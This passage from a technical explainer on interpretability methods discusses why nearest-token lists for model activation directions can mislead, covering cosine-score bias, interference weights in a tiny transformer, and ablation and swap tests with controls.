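Choosing the list's tokens for their large $c$ tends to make the first term large. Two tokens that each have a cosine of 0.6 with the direction get 0.36 from this term, even if the rest of their embeddings have nothing in common. For an isotropic random direction in GPT-2-large, the top cosines are about 0.12, so the term adds about 0.014. A real direction can therefore beat every random control on this score because it lies closer to some tokens, whether or not those tokens share a meaning.

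A list can score high even if its tokens are unreadable. For example, a direction that points toward a cluster of glitch tokens gives a list with a very high average cosine, but the list looks like junk to any reader.

Neuroscience has had a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions work showing that researchers found spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behavior when they used the same data to choose brain regions and to measure their effects (a "non-independent" analysis).

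Average cosine is still useful for measuring how tightly a list's tokens cluster, as long as the researcher reports the same score for the controls. But evidence of a shared meaning has to come from another source, such as blind raters or word vectors from a separate model. A separate model trained on similar text is only partly independent.

### A readable list may not show what the model uses

If a list passes, the chosen controls seldom match its theme. This result is about where the direction points relative to the vocabulary, but the model may still rarely activate the direction, or other components may cancel its effect.

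Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show how this can happen in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting *E* after *IN*. In such a small model, the score of each possible next token is the sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention, and one through the feed-forward block.

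None of the three paths ranks *E* first. The direct path favors *Mrs*, the attention path favors *ely*, and the feed-forward path favors *ATION*. But all three give *E* a fairly high score, and it comes first in the sum. Some invented numbers show the arithmetic:

| Path | *Mrs* | *ely* | *ATION* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Attention | −2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Feed-forward | −1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
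| Sum | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

Anyone who read only each path's top token would have three wrong ideas about the prediction and miss the token the paths jointly support.

Larger models also have components that push the same token's score in opposite directions. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where a feed-forward layer in a 24-layer GPT-2 moved a token to first place and the token stayed there through the remaining layers. Among the ten value vectors that contributed most to the layer's output, the highest score for this token was typically 8.5, the lowest was −4.9, and the average was only 1.3.

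The top token can be misleading even for a single direction. In the tiny model, the output token with the largest direct weight from *IN* is *utions*, which makes it the first entry in a list of the tokens nearest to the embedding of *IN* by dot product. But *utions* never follows *IN* in the training text, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call it an *interference weight* and attribute such weights to the need to fit many connections into only 256 dimensions.

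They use two measures to find interference weights. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its *helpfulness* is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it. For a weight $w$ that leads from a source to an output token, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2 \; E\!\left[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\right],$$

where $s$ is how active the source is, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, and $E$ is an average over the text. A nearest-token list reflects only $w$. Suppose that $s = 1$, one weight is 4 but its token has a probability of just 0.0001, and another weight is 1 and its token has a probability of 0.3. The effectiveness is 0.0008 for the first and 0.105 for the second, so the smaller weight matters about 130 times as much.

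Sorting the weights from *IN* by effectiveness removes *utions* from the top and moves *E* up to second, behind *T*. The other leading tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of weights raises the prediction error by 0.01 nats (a unit of information), compared with a total error of about 3.4.

The largest weights are not always interference. One feature in the same model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights point to the pieces of Chinese characters that it helps predict, so an ordinary nearest-token list would describe it well. The study covers just one tiny model, and Turner and colleagues say that their measures do not scale easily to large ones. It shows that a prominent token can be irrelevant to what a model does, but not how often this happens in models that people use.

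### Interventions that test use

To find out whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the direction's activity and see how the output changes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a correlational way of describing features from a causal one. The correlational method reads the top and bottom tokens of the feature's vector. The causal method runs the model on 32 random prompts, amplifies the feature and records which tokens' logits change most.

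The researchers also tested whether descriptions based on token lists predict what a feature does. A judge model read a description and three sets of text, one written while the researchers amplified the feature and two while they amplified other features chosen at random. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right set about 57% of the time using descriptions from token lists, compared with 49% using descriptions from texts that activate the feature. The lists therefore contain some information about the features' effects.

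Amplification has two weaknesses as a test of whether the model uses a direction. It can push the direction far beyond its normal range, so it shows what the direction can do rather than what it normally does. And if the researcher adds the direction near the end of the model, the logits of its nearest tokens rise almost automatically, because those tokens were listed for their high dot product with it. Finding that *coffee* becomes more likely after adding the drinks vector to the last layer would add little to what the list already shows.

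Removing the direction during normal operation is a better test. At each position in the text, the researcher replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1. If the model uses the drinks direction to predict drinks, it should get worse at predicting them in ordinary text about cafés, and much less so in text about tax law. Measuring the error on the words that actually come next also reveals interference, because removing a harmful direction makes the predictions better.

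Removing a direction can fail to reveal its effect if another direction carries the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Setting $A$ to 0 never changes the output, because $B$ still carries the input. But setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that $A$ can affect the output.

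For a direction, the corresponding test is a swap. The researcher measures the direction's activity $a$ in a sentence about drinks and copies it into a sentence that could end in many ways, such as "On the table was a bottle of":

$$x' = x + (a - x \cdot v)\,v.$$

Because $a$ comes from real text, it stays within the direction's normal range, though it may be unusual in combination with the new sentence. If drinks become more likely, including drinks not on the list, the direction can influence the prediction in the way its theme suggests. If swapping the value has an effect but removing the direction has none, the model may have a backup for that direction.

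These experiments also need controls, and the rank formula works for them. The researcher repeats the removal or swap with other directions and counts how many affect drinks at least as much. Isotropic random directions would be too easy to beat, because activations usually have only a small component along them, so removing one changes very little. Other real directions from the same layer that are about as strongly active in the test sentences are a fairer comparison.

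### What a failure leaves open

A list can fail just because the test was too weak. In the earlier example, a list that beats 97% of random lists still fails 18% of the time with 99 controls and 44% of the time with 19. A p-value of 0.08 means the evidence fell short of the cutoff. It would be reasonable to test the same direction again with new controls and new raters, if the researcher reports both results.

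The controls may also contain the same information as the real list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that when probes were used to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did better than copies with random weights. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Token embeddings already contain much of it, and it survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, a list of foods may do no better than covariance-matched controls because many directions in the layer relate to food.

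Some meaningful directions can't produce a clear list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that descriptions based on the vocabulary may fail for features that are hard to express in words, such as a token's position in the text. Their token-list descriptions were also worse at predicting what a feature does in early layers.

A direction may also respond to one thing and promote another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 features, one based on its token list and one on the texts that activate it. Both descriptions had passed the paper's tests. They were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the description from the token list was either broader or covered a different aspect of the feature. One feature responded to business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so a researcher who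 expected business terms would have called its token list a failure.
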